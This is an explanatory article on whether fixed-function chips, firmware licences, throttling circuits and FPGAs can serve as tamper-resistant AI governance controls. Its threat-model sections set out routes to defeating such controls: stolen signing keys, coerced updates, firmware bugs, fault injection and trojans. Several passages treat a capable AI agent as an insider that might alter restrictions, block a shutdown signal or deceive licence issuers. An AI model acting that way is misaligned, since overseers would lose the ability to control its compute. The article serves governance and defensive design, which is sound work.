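# Can fixed-function chips provide a tamper-resistant base for AI governance?

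## What is an on-chip usage control, and which parts of a chip are fixed?

An on-chip usage control is a mechanism on an AI chip, or right beside it, that reports, limits or blocks how people use the chip. Policy papers usually call it a hardware-enabled mechanism. The chips concerned are accelerators, mainly data-centre GPUs such as NVIDIA's H100, which do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. A usage control might stop an accelerator from working after someone has smuggled it abroad, or count how much computing went into a model so that a regulator can check the developer's claims.

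The idea in roughly its current form dates from January 2024. On 8 January, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms". Ten days later the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a working paper on the same subject by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Since then, the number of proposals has grown faster than the hardware has developed. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts the proposals into 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement. It rates on-chip metering of computation as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype.

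### Why put the control on the chip

Computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because anyone can copy those, while chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them could leave nearly all other electronics alone.

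Some laws already base rules on computing power. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of them has an independent technical way to verify them.

Export controls have a similar gap. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The main defence is a blacklist of buyers, but adding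 a shell company to it can take years of investigation, while setting up a new one takes days at most and costs a few thousand dollars. Because officials can't track chips, the controls also apply to whole classes of chip regardless of who is buying.

A control that travels with the chip would, in principle, help with both problems. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act as a congressional bill that would require "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export.

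Usage controls understandably cause unease. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for government access to voice messages. Objections about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. CNAS argues that usage controls need no secret monitoring, and that similar mechanisms already exist in ordinary products: iPhones block unauthorised applications, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Intel sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors. These precedents show that the building blocks exist, but they are weaker evidence that owners would accept a control that works against them, or that it would hold up if they didn't.

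### The main kinds

The mildest on-chip usage control is a meter, which counts something that tracks the amount of AI work, such as floating-point operations, data moved to memory, or clock cycles. Accelerators already contain counters like these for debugging and performance tuning, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset them, which makes them poor evidence about the user. A meter for governance would have to be one the owner can't alter. It would also need a trustworthy way to report its readings. The chip could do this by adding them to an attestation, which is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the code it is running.

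Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a private key unique to that chip, and the server times the exchange. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, since light covers only 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Several servers can narrow the area. The result is often precise enough to show that a chip isn't in a particular country, but far too coarse to identify the building it's in.

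A usage licence lets a chip do only a set amount of work. It needs a signed message that specifies this allowance, a meter to count the work, and a way to slow or stop the chip when the allowance runs out. Both of the January 2024 papers proposed this. It is usually called offline licensing because the chip needs no network connection. The owner can download the licence on another machine and transfer it to the chip.

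Most off-switches are licences that expire. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a disconnected, shielded chip in an unknown place. The workable version is a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving fresh permission.

Other proposals limit how chips connect, since training the largest models takes thousands of accelerators with fast links between them. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set", a preassembled group of chips that can exchange data at full speed only with each other, and an alternative in which a regulator can raise or lower a cap on the number of connected chips. The fixed set is awkward in practice because chips in large clusters break and need replacing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the most adjustable design, flexHEG, which pairs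 an accelerator with a "guarantee processor", a small auditable processor that monitors the accelerator and can check compliance with agreed rules held in its firmware.

### What fabrication actually fixes

How permanent any of these controls is depends on where in the chip it sits, and the usual vocabulary is misleading on this point.

A foundry is a factory that makes chips from a designer's files. When it makes an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), it fixes the chip's circuits permanently. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) leaves the foundry as a grid of logic blocks with no assigned function. A configuration file called the bitstream then sets which circuit the FPGA implements, and most types can later be reconfigured with a different bitstream.

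A GPU is an ASIC, so nobody can reprogram its circuits after the foundry has made them. (Trade writing often contrasts GPUs with "AI ASICs", meaning custom accelerators such as Google's TPU, but the foundry fixes the circuits of both.) However, many of a GPU's circuits are processors, which run stored programs that can be changed, so a limit built into a GPU may still be removable. Much of the stored code is firmware, low-level code that the manufacturer can usually replace with a signed update. Drivers and ordinary software run above the firmware and change all the time.

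Fixed-function logic is circuitry that does one job and runs no stored program that anyone could replace, such as a block that only performs encryption. People often say "ASIC" when they mean fixed-function logic, but "ASIC" is a broader term. A modern GPU contains plenty of fixed-function logic alongside its programmable processors.

Two parts of a GPU besides its circuits resist rewriting. One is its read-only boot code, the first instructions that run at power-on. The other is one-time-programmable memory, usually a bank of tiny fuses on the chip. Writing a fuse changes a bit permanently, but someone can still write a blank fuse years after the sale. It therefore helps to distinguish "fixed" (settled at manufacture) from "write-once" (permanent once written).

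The H100 has all of these layers. NVIDIA publishes few details about the chip's security features, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*) pieced together how they work, partly by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's drivers and the chip. They describe several small security and control processors inside the GPU. The main control processor starts from immutable boot code, and NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses during manufacture. But the firmware that the processor then runs normally comes with driver releases so that NVIDIA can update it, and the setting that switches the GPU into its confidential mode can be stored in rewritable memory attached to the chip.

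The layers all depend on the root of trust, the part of a system that every other security check relies on and that nothing else checks. At power-on, the root verifies the signature on the first piece of firmware, which then verifies the next piece, and so on. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU will run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. This guarantees that the firmware is NVIDIA's, but NVIDIA can still change what it does in the next release, and the chip will accept the new version.

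### Following a licence through a chip

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version of offline licensing simple enough to install on existing accelerators through a firmware update. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six. The plan is now historical, but it is specific enough to check at each step whether the part involved is fixed, write-once or updatable.

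When the chip boots, before any licence check, fixed read-only code starts the chain of signature checks on the firmware. A version counter, which is write-once if stored in fuses, records the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. Without that counter, an owner could reinstall an earlier version that has a valid signature but no licensing code.

The next two steps happen off the chip. First, the owner sends the chip's device ID to the regulator, by email if need be. Then, if the regulator approves, it uses its private key to sign a small file containing the device ID, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. The paper's example grants 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible rate for a data-centre GPU.

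When the owner loads the file, the firmware checks the following:

- The signature has to match the regulator's public key. That key sits inside the firmware (updatable), so what protects it is the manufacturer's signature on the firmware as a whole.
- The device ID in the licence has to match the chip's own (write-once, in a typical design).
- The licence number has to be higher than any the chip has used before, so that a single licence can't serve over and over.
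- The allowance has to be sensible, for instance not negative.

The hard part is keeping a record of used licences. Ordinary flash memory is poorly suited to this because an owner may be able to restore it to an earlier state. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, which can be written only once, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. That limits the number of licences over the chip's lifetime, so each one has to cover a longer period. If the chip has no suitable memory, it could generate a new random request every time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it.

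If the licence passes every check, the firmware adds its allowance to a meter and the chip runs normally. The circuits that count clock cycles are fixed, but the code that compares the count with the allowance can be updated. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts and checks for another licence. Switching the chip off before then loses the remaining allowance, because saving it would require secure memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't.

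Petrie's 2025 paper moves essentially the same check into hard-wired blocks. Comparing the two designs shows how much of a usage control can shift from one category to another without changing what it does.

| Step | 2024 firmware design | 2025 hard-wired design |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who gets a licence | Off the chip | Off the chip |
| Storing the authoriser's public key | Updatable (in firmware) | Fixed (in the wiring) |
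| Checking the signature | Updatable code | Fixed circuit |
| Tying the licence to one chip | Write-once device ID | Fresh random number from a fixed circuit |
| Preventing reuse | Write-once record, if fuses are free | The same random number |
| Counting use | Fixed counter, updatable code | Fixed circuit |
| Stopping the chip | Updatable code | Fixed circuit |

In the 2024 design, nearly every rule can be updated, and the fixed parts mainly determine who may update them. The rules were made updatable so that they could reach chips customers had already bought, and so that a later update could add finer controls.

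The 2025 design needs new chips. It spreads thousands of small blocks across each chip. Each block has its own copy of the check and its own piece of logic that the chip needs to compute properly. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie puts the authoriser's key in the wiring rather than fuses because someone could write fuses wrongly after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. The microcontroller that carries licences to the blocks can stay ordinary and changeable, since the design treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted.

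### The owner as the adversary

Most chip security protects the user from threats such as thieves or malicious software. A usage control restricts the user, so O'Gara and colleagues write that the users themselves could be the attackers. The user owns the chip, keeps it in a building they control, and can attack it for as long as it stays useful, which O'Gara and colleagues assume is around three years for an accelerator.

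Existing security features were not designed to restrain a chip's operator in the way a usage control must. The H100's confidential computing mode protects a cloud customer's data from whoever operates the machine. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the operator can tamper with traffic to the GPU, load other firmware or pull the card out, but sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe inside, are out of scope. Excluding those attacks is more reasonable when the operator is a cloud company with a reputation to lose than when the operator is the party being restrained. CNAS says that commercial versions of these technologies typically don't defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A good record in phones and cloud servers is therefore only partial evidence that these features would be secure enough for usage controls.

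The regulator's one advantage is scale. The largest developers train on about 100,000 accelerators at once, so a single unlocked chip is of little use to them. Petrie cares most about attacks that someone could repeat cheaply across thousands of chips, and the 2025 design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more. Scale helps some controls less than others. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could undermine a limit on cluster size.

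Several terms describe how a device stands up to physical interference, and writers often blur them. O'Gara and colleagues define them by what an attacker can afford:

- Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to alter or read out by physical means. It raises the cost beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all.
- Tamper-evident hardware doesn't prevent interference. It leaves a trace that an inspector can find, which is only useful if somebody inspects.
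- Tamper-responsive hardware (they write "tamper-respondent") detects interference and reacts, for example by erasing keys or disabling the chip.

They reserve "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker could beat. Proposals use the word more loosely; the flexHEG design, for example, specifies a "tamper-proof enclosure". The neutral term is "secure enclosure", which means a sealed, monitored casing around a chip, a board or a whole rack.

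### Four questions about any usage control

A usage control can be "secure" in any of four senses, and being secure in one does little to make it secure in the others.

- Can anyone rewrite the control? This is a matter of firmware, bitstreams, fuses and signing keys. It is where the choice between fixed and reprogrammable hardware makes the most direct difference, and where Petrie's two designs differ most clearly.
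- Can the owner defeat it physically? A circuit that nobody can reprogram is still an object on somebody's bench, and permanence alone doesn't stop them from damaging it or working around it.
- Is the chip the intended one? Somebody could swap in a different chip, or plant a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuits during design or manufacture. In that case fabrication makes the wrong circuit permanent.
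- Is the control itself right? The design may contain a mistake, or the rule may have made sense only when the chip was new. The authority holding the key may also be one that nobody should have trusted with it. The Clipper chip's back door was there by design, and much of the objection was to the design.

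## What does fixing a control in silicon prevent?

Once the foundry has made a chip, no file, command or program can alter its fixed-function logic. Anyone who wants a different circuit has to modify the chip physically or replace it. Building a usage control into this logic therefore prevents tampering with it through network intrusion, a malicious or coerced update, a stolen firmware-signing key, or software running on the machine, including an AI agent.

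Signed firmware closes some of these routes too. The case for fixed logic therefore depends on how much further it goes.

### What signed firmware already stops

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the flexHEG proposal, describes two protections that make firmware harder to change than ordinary software. Secure boot lets a device run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection makes it also reject releases that are too old.

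Secure boot is a chain of signature checks that begins at the root of trust. Nothing checks the first stage, so its firmware must be immutable, according to *Immutable Root of Trust (IRT)*, a page of Microchip's technical documentation. Even a control written entirely in firmware therefore depends on first-stage code that can't be changed.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open specification from an industry consortium, gives data-centre chips, including GPUs, read-only boot code. This code authenticates the first firmware, records its fingerprint and starts it. The chip can then include the fingerprint in an attestation, which lets an outsider check what the chip booted.

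Rollback protection lets a chip reject old firmware releases, whose signatures stay valid even after someone finds a security hole in them. It relies on a version counter like the one in Petrie's firmware licensing design. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, fuses on the chip record the minimum version number, and the boot code checks each release against it before the firmware runs. Raising the minimum means blowing another fuse, so it can only go up. Whoever deploys the chip chooses when to raise it, so a chip running version 10 might still accept versions 7 to 9 in case the new release causes trouble. With 32 fuses, the minimum can't go above 32. Once it gets there, the chip still rejects earlier versions, but nobody can retire later ones.

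Write-once memory can also make a weakness permanent. The same specification includes a fuse, meant for development and manufacturing devices, that turns off the version check. If someone blows it on a production chip, that chip permanently loses rollback protection.

### Comparing the four routes

Secure boot stops an intruder who reaches the machine over a network from installing their own firmware, and rollback protection stops them from installing an old release below the minimum. But secure boot only establishes who signed the code, which may still contain a bug that lets the intruder take control while it runs. In its threat model for the most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes that the attacker fully controls all changeable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own privileged firmware. A hardware vault that software can't read protects those secrets. A fixed-function usage control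 applies the same approach to rules. An intruder may find an input that the circuit handles wrongly, but the circuit has no stored program for them to take over or replace.

Secure boot doesn't protect against an update signed by the key's legitimate holder. A dishonest employee could sign a release that removes the limit, or a government could order the company to sign one, and the chip would accept it as genuine. Caliptra partly addresses this by requiring the chip's owner to sign too, so the manufacturer can't push an update alone. This helps an owner who distrusts the manufacturer, but it does little for a regulator, since an owner would be happy to sign a release that loosens the rules.

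FlexHEG spreads the authority more widely. Petrie and Aarne specify that the chip should accept a rule change only if enough pre-specified stakeholders approve it. An attacker would then have to corrupt or coerce several parties instead of one. However, Petrie and Aarne also allow updates to the approval rules themselves, so the protection lasts only as long as the stakeholders want it to.

Fixed logic has no updates to sign, so after the sale nobody can loosen the limit, tighten it, or add surveillance to the circuit. A foreign buyer might care more about the guarantee against tightening and surveillance. The drawback is that nobody can repair the circuit.

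A stolen signing key is worse than a single bad update because the thief can sign any firmware they like. The manufacturer can revoke the key. CHIPS Alliance's documentation for Caliptra's boot code lists fuses that hold a hash (a short fingerprint) of the manufacturer's public keys, and others that mark individual keys as revoked. One of the supported signature schemes has only four revocation bits, so there are few replacement keys. Revocation also has to reach each chip, and an owner who wants to use the stolen key has no reason to cooperate.

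Fixed logic removes the firmware-signing key as a target, but a licensing scheme also relies on the private key the regulator uses to sign licences. In Petrie's hard-wired off-switch, the matching public key is part of the wiring. Someone who stole the regulator's private key couldn't rewrite the check, but they could issue licences that pass it, and nobody could replace the public key in chips already sold. Hard-wiring the control therefore makes it more important to guard the regulator's private key.

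The fourth route is software on the machine itself, where the attacker might be an AI system. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, treat a capable AI agent as an insider threat because it needs broad access to be useful and runs in the same software environment as many of its restrictions, so it may be able to change them. A control in signed firmware is harder for an agent to reach, since the agent can't produce the manufacturer's signature. But the firmware still exchanges commands and data with the rest of the machine, and any bug in how it handles them gives an attacker a way in. Trusted execution environments are a similar technology, protected areas of a processor that are supposed to isolate code from the rest of the machine. Petrie and Aarne note that significant flaws sometimes turn up in them, and that attackers can exploit some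 of these flaws without invasive physical work.

If a circuit has no interface that software can see, an AI agent can't use software to change it. The agent could still try to deceive the people who issue licences, which no circuit design prevents.

Fixed logic has the least advantage against outsiders who can neither sign firmware nor find a bug in it, because secure boot already stops them. It has the most against the manufacturer, anyone who can coerce the manufacturer, and anyone who has stolen its signing key. In an agreement between rival states, where one side's companies make most of the chips, the other side may worry most about these attackers.

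### Putting the control on the accelerator's die

A control in fixed logic is often also on the same die (piece of silicon) as the accelerator, which makes it harder to leave out or bypass.

A control built into the accelerator's die is harder to leave out because a foundry prints every copy of a die from the same set of photomasks, the patterns that define each layer of circuitry. When the control is a separate component, someone in the supply chain could divert some of the accelerators before a factory attaches it. Petrie and Aarne point out that this is much harder when the guarantee processor is on the same mask as the accelerator.

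A control built into the accelerator chip is harder to bypass because signals between the control and the accelerator never leave the chip. A separate component has to communicate over connections on the circuit board, which are easier to reach. CHIPS Alliance similarly concludes that a reasonably skilled physical attacker can bypass the detection features of a separate root-of-trust chip, while a root of trust embedded in the main chip is much harder to defeat.

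This benefit comes from the control's location and doesn't require fixed logic. Firmware running on one of a GPU's own processors also keeps its signals inside the chip. A fixed-function chip soldered onto the board beside the GPU lacks this benefit, even though its circuits are permanent. Proposals that favour "hardware" over "firmware" can easily attribute the benefit to permanent circuits when it comes from building the control into the GPU.

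Petrie and Aarne expect a control spread deeply through an accelerator to be harder to disable physically, and Petrie's off-switch takes this approach with thousands of small blocks. But such a control is also harder for outsiders to audit and harder to move to another type of accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the guarantee processor its own block on the die, so that the manufacturer could publish that part of the design without revealing the rest.

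The main practical obstacle to integrated controls is time, because they need the chip designer's help and can't be added to existing accelerators. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding the control to all leading designs might take one to four years. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that an older generation stays useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. Together, these figures imply that chips without the control could stay useful for 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. That timeline is hard to reconcile with flexHEG's goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, which is why the proposal also considers retrofitted parts and firmware.

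### A throttle built from fixed circuits

Most usage controls exist only as proposals, but Ma and Forzani, at Princeton University, have measured the overhead and effect of one in simulation. Their circuits are meant to slow AI work down without stopping the chip. They consider a full shutdown too blunt because it also halts harmless work, and because a threat from an AI system may be too uncertain to justify it. With a throttle, the AI system can produce the same work more slowly, which gives people time to investigate, or it can switch to a weaker model.

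The researchers modelled an NVIDIA A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100, using AccelSim, which simulates a GPU clock cycle by clock cycle. They ran the main calculations that language models need on the simulated chip, with sizes taken from three open models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They looked separately at the two phases of answering a request: prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once, and decode, in which it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

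They tried ten restrictions on the chip's memory system, tightening them in steps to as little as one eighth of the normal resource or as much as eight times the normal delay. Of the four that looked most promising, three act on the L2 cache, which is on-chip memory that all the GPU's cores use. The fourth limits how many sections of its fast local memory, called shared memory, a core can use at once.

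| Restriction at its deepest setting | Performance lost in prefill | Performance lost in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size cut to 1/8 | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 cache delay raised 8 times | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 cache bandwidth cut to 1/8 | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared memory access cut to 1/8 | 63% | 17% | None |

The reported performance loss is up to 80%, but no single restriction achieves that in both phases. An operator who wanted to slow a whole request would need at least two restrictions, one for each phase. Combining restrictions on the same phase usually brings diminishing returns, because tightening one part of the memory system matters less once another part is the bottleneck. A few pairs reinforced each other, but they all involved cuts to the GPU's main memory, which weren't among the four restrictions chosen.

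The restrictions add very little circuitry. Ma and Forzani say each one needs fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, which are circuits that store one bit each, though two of the four go slightly over. All four together would need 26,200, on a type of chip that has tens of billions of transistors. The designs need so few because they adapt mechanisms that processors already use for other purposes, such as dividing a cache between programs.

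The throttle also acts quickly. The circuits change level in one clock cycle, and in the prefill tests performance settled within about 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. Even the slowest case takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at the A100's clock speed. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip in the units.)

The most interesting result for governance may be how selective the restrictions are. Ma and Forzani also ran six programs that weren't language models, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics. The memory restrictions slowed these programs far less than the targeted AI work, except for one that also relies on shared memory. Disabling cores slowed nearly everything. A memory throttle might therefore limit AI work while leaving the chip useful for other things.

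The tests covered only inference, which means running finished models. They didn't measure how much these restrictions would slow training, which many proposed rules concern. Nobody has built the circuits into a real GPU, although Ma and Forzani expect the trends to carry over to newer GPUs.

Ma and Forzani assume that the throttle is secure. Their adversary may be an AI agent, a malicious person, or both, and may have physical access to the chip. They assume that neither can alter the on-chip hardware, and that the throttle has no interface visible to software. It follows from these assumptions that software can't switch the throttle off. They also argue that an agent would gain little by rewriting its code to suit the reduced resources, because the code they tested already adapts to what is available. The study doesn't examine whether a determined owner could physically disable the circuits.

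The throttle also needs a trigger. This could be an on-chip detector of dangerous behaviour, which would depend on progress in understanding what AI models do internally, or a signal from a trusted authority. Ma and Forzani say that the chip must validate this signal cryptographically and cite Petrie's off-switch as a way to do this. Validation prevents forgery, but they acknowledge that an AI model or a person might try to block the signal. An expiring licence handles blocking better because the chip stops when no message arrives. The throttling circuits are therefore only part of a usage control, which would still depend on keys and on a decision made elsewhere.

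### Chips with one model wired in

The strictest way to fix what a chip does is to build a particular AI model into it. A GPU loads a model's weights (the numbers set by training) from memory, so it can run any model that fits. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes making the weights part of the circuit, so that each chip runs only one model.

The design saves circuitry because a circuit that multiplies by one known number is simpler than one that must handle any number. To multiply a number by 0.375, a circuit can add a quarter of that number to an eighth of it. Dividing by four or eight in binary only shifts the digits, which takes nothing but wiring, so the whole operation needs one adder. Li puts that at 16 logic gates, compared with about 250 for a general multiplier. Data flows through a fixed arrangement of arithmetic units, and the chip runs no instructions.

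Li's security claim is about the theft of a company's model. Li estimates that someone with access to an ordinary GPU can copy a model's weights with software for about $2,000, while recovering them from the wiring would take specialised equipment and expertise costing more than $50,000. Li acknowledges that an attacker might get them for less by studying the chip's power use, which follows repeatable patterns because the weights never change. Li doesn't propose the chip as a way to govern AI or to restrict what its owner does, and the high cost of reading a circuit doesn't show that bypassing it would be expensive.

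Li tested the idea with small prototypes on an FPGA development board, first a network of 16,384 multiplications and then a single artificial neuron with 64 inputs. The hard-wired network needed more than three times the logic the FPGA had, so it never ran on the board. The hard-wired neuron used 45% less logic than a conventional one. Li did not make a chip, and the figures for energy, cost and full-size models come from calculations.

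*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes another design that encodes weights in metal wires. It justifies the design on cost and efficiency, and reports a 112-fold reduction in photomask costs, which matter because every new model needs new masks. The startup Taalas has a working product, the HC1, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model wired in. Its co-founder Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, reports speeds of 17,000 tokens a second for each user and says the company can turn a new model into silicon in two months. In August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to acquire Taalas. Like Li, Taalas presents its chips as faster and cheaper, and makes no governance claim for them.

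These chips can't replace general accelerators. They can't train models, because training changes the weights and theirs are fixed. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from mid-2024. Li considers the approach unsuitable for models that change often, and the proposed design still needs an ordinary processor to handle attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. AMD also intends to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. A regulator could be unusually sure which weights such a chip contains, but developers would still need programmable accelerators to train the next model, and most usage controls are meant for those accelerators.

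Even wiring a model's weights into a chip doesn't completely fix the model's behaviour. Bajic says that the HC1 supports low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customers can use to fine-tune the model. A regulator would therefore need to know whether a chip fixes the model's behaviour or only its original weights.

### Threats that permanence doesn't address

Fixing a control in silicon doesn't protect it from physical interference. CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra excludes attacks that open the chip's package, but it includes externally induced faults, which it lists as a threat even to the read-only boot code. Such faults may let an attacker who can't rewrite an instruction make the chip execute it wrongly. Petrie's distributed off-switches and the various secure enclosures are attempts to defend against an owner with physical access to the chip.

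Permanence also doesn't prove where a chip came from, because a counterfeit's circuits are just as permanent. Caliptra gives each chip a unique identity for attestation, but CHIPS Alliance warns that with the first version alone, an adversary in the supply chain could impersonate a chip when the manufacturer certifies that identity. The specification leaves factory security procedures to others.

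Finally, a permanent circuit may contain a mistake. Caliptra's rollback fuses have this problem on a small scale. If a firmware release raises the minimum version by mistake, CHIPS Alliance says nobody can undo it, and the manufacturer has to publish new firmware with a version number at least that high. This remedy works only because the rest of the firmware can change. A mistake in a hard-wired licence check would be permanent in every chip made from those masks.

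## What does an FPGA offer that an ASIC does not, and at what cost?

A mistake in a licence check can be corrected if the check is implemented in an FPGA instead of hard-wired, because someone can load a new bitstream. But someone could also load a bitstream without the check. An FPGA-based usage control is therefore only as secure as the arrangements for deciding which bitstreams the chip accepts.

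With an FPGA, unlike an ASIC, a party that distrusts the foundry doesn't have to give it the circuit design, because the circuit is loaded after the foundry has made the chip.

### How a bitstream becomes a circuit

The nuclear industry uses FPGAs to replace ageing control electronics. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide, *Application of Field Programmable Gate Arrays in Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2016), describes the typical layout as a grid of logic blocks, a mesh of wires between them, and input/output blocks that connect the grid to the rest of the circuit board.

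A logic block can work by looking up its output in stored bits. A block with four inputs can receive 16 combinations of zeros and ones, so 16 bits specify its output for each one. One setting of those bits makes the block output 1 only when all four inputs are 1, and another makes it output 1 when any of them is. The bitstream supplies these bits for every block, along with the settings that determine which crossing wires are connected.

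Engineers describe the circuit in a hardware description language. The FPGA vendor's software then translates that description into parts that the particular chip has, finds a place for each part, works out the wiring and generates the bitstream.

A configured FPGA is a circuit, so its parts work at the same time and it needs no operating system. According to the IAEA, this makes simple designs easier to test and predict than software on a microprocessor, because faults such as infinite loops can't occur. However, some regulators, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treat designing an FPGA configuration as a form of software development.

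This advantage shrinks if engineers configure the FPGA as a processor, which then runs programs like any other processor. The guarantee processor in flexHEG has to run general-purpose logic so that it can support different rules. If engineers built it entirely inside an FPGA, the rules would still be software, and the circuit running them would be changeable too.

### SRAM, flash and antifuse

FPGAs differ in how they store their configuration, and this determines how easily anyone can change it.

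Most high-performance FPGAs use SRAM (static random-access memory), which loses its contents when the power goes off, so the chip must reload its bitstream every time it starts. *A survey on security features in modern FPGAs* rates SRAM-based FPGAs as less secure than other types for this reason, but says they are the only choice for the most demanding applications.

Flash-based FPGAs store their configuration on the same chip as the logic and retain it without power, so they don't have to load it from outside at each start. Someone can still erase the configuration and write another. The IAEA warns that manufacturers guarantee flash storage for only a limited period, such as 10 years. That limit would matter in a power station but probably not in an AI accelerator, which may be useful for around three years.

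An antifuse FPGA can be configured only once. A high current creates a permanent connection between two wires, which is the opposite of blowing a fuse. Electronic Design's *What are the configuration programming differences between antifuse, flash, and SRAM-based FPGAs?* explains that these connections are part of the logic fabric itself. The owner has to replace the chip to change the circuit.

| Type | Configuration after power-off | Can someone load a different one? | Manufacturing technology |
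|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Lost, then reloaded at the next start | Yes | Newest |
| Flash | Kept | Yes | One or more generations behind |
| Antifuse | Kept | No | One or more generations behind |

The last column comes from *FPGA Technology I*, teaching material from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. That column helps explain why anyone who wants a fast FPGA usually chooses the type that reloads its configuration at every start.

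Reprogrammability is a matter of degree. Once programmed, an antifuse FPGA's logic is more permanent than the firmware on an H100, even though the H100 is an ASIC. Whether a chip is an FPGA or an ASIC is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can rewrite a usage control on it. It's more useful to ask what would have to change for the control to behave differently, and who could change it.

### Why a distrustful party might prefer an FPGA

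In an agreement between rival states, the side that doesn't make the chips will also worry that they contain hidden functions. Petrie and Aarne suggest FPGAs as one way to reassure parties that nobody has put a backdoor in the guarantee processor, and they give three reasons.

Their first reason is that the parties can publish the configuration for anyone to audit. A company can publish an ASIC design too, but a foundry then has to make the chip, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the chip matches the design. With an FPGA, the parties could load the published configuration themselves.

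An auditor still has to trust the vendor's software, at least in part, and the FPGA itself. The software translates the hardware description, which people can read, into the bitstream that the chip loads. The IAEA notes that mathematical techniques can check the early part of this translation by showing that the list of parts matches the original description. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), which sets out levels of assurance for custom chips, defines hardware assurance for both ASICs and FPGAs as confidence in the device and its configuration. Publishing the bitstream helps with the configuration but doesn't show that the device is genuine.

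Petrie and Aarne also suggest that physical irregularities might be easier to spot in an FPGA, because much of the chip consists of the same block repeated many times. They report no test of this.

Petrie and Aarne's remaining reason is that many different configurations can carry out the same logic. Citing 2014 work by Mal-Sarkar and colleagues, they say these equivalent variants could make many hardware trojans impractical. A trojan that depends on one arrangement of the circuit may not work if the parties use another.

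*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that records fingerprints of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. It recommends FPGAs for the gateway's processing, describing them as "inherently more secure against supply chain attacks" because an attacker can't anticipate the circuit. It acknowledges limited exceptions, such as the chip's input and output connections, whose locations the manufacturer fixes in advance.

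The argument seems sound for the programmable part of the chip. It is weaker for the built-in circuits that check bitstreams, because the manufacturer designs those and knows what they will do. Publishing a configuration also weakens the argument, because anyone making later batches of the FPGA then knows which circuit to expect. Buying the chips before publishing the design would avoid this problem, and using equivalent variants would at least reduce it.

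FPGAs already do similar work where people have reasons to cheat. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, which uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to record trading traffic with precise timestamps. Traders may want to hide their activity, and regulators want complete records. This is good evidence that the technology is fast and reliable enough for serious monitoring. It is weaker evidence that the technology can resist tampering by its owner, because the exchange runs the devices and they aren't on the traders' premises.

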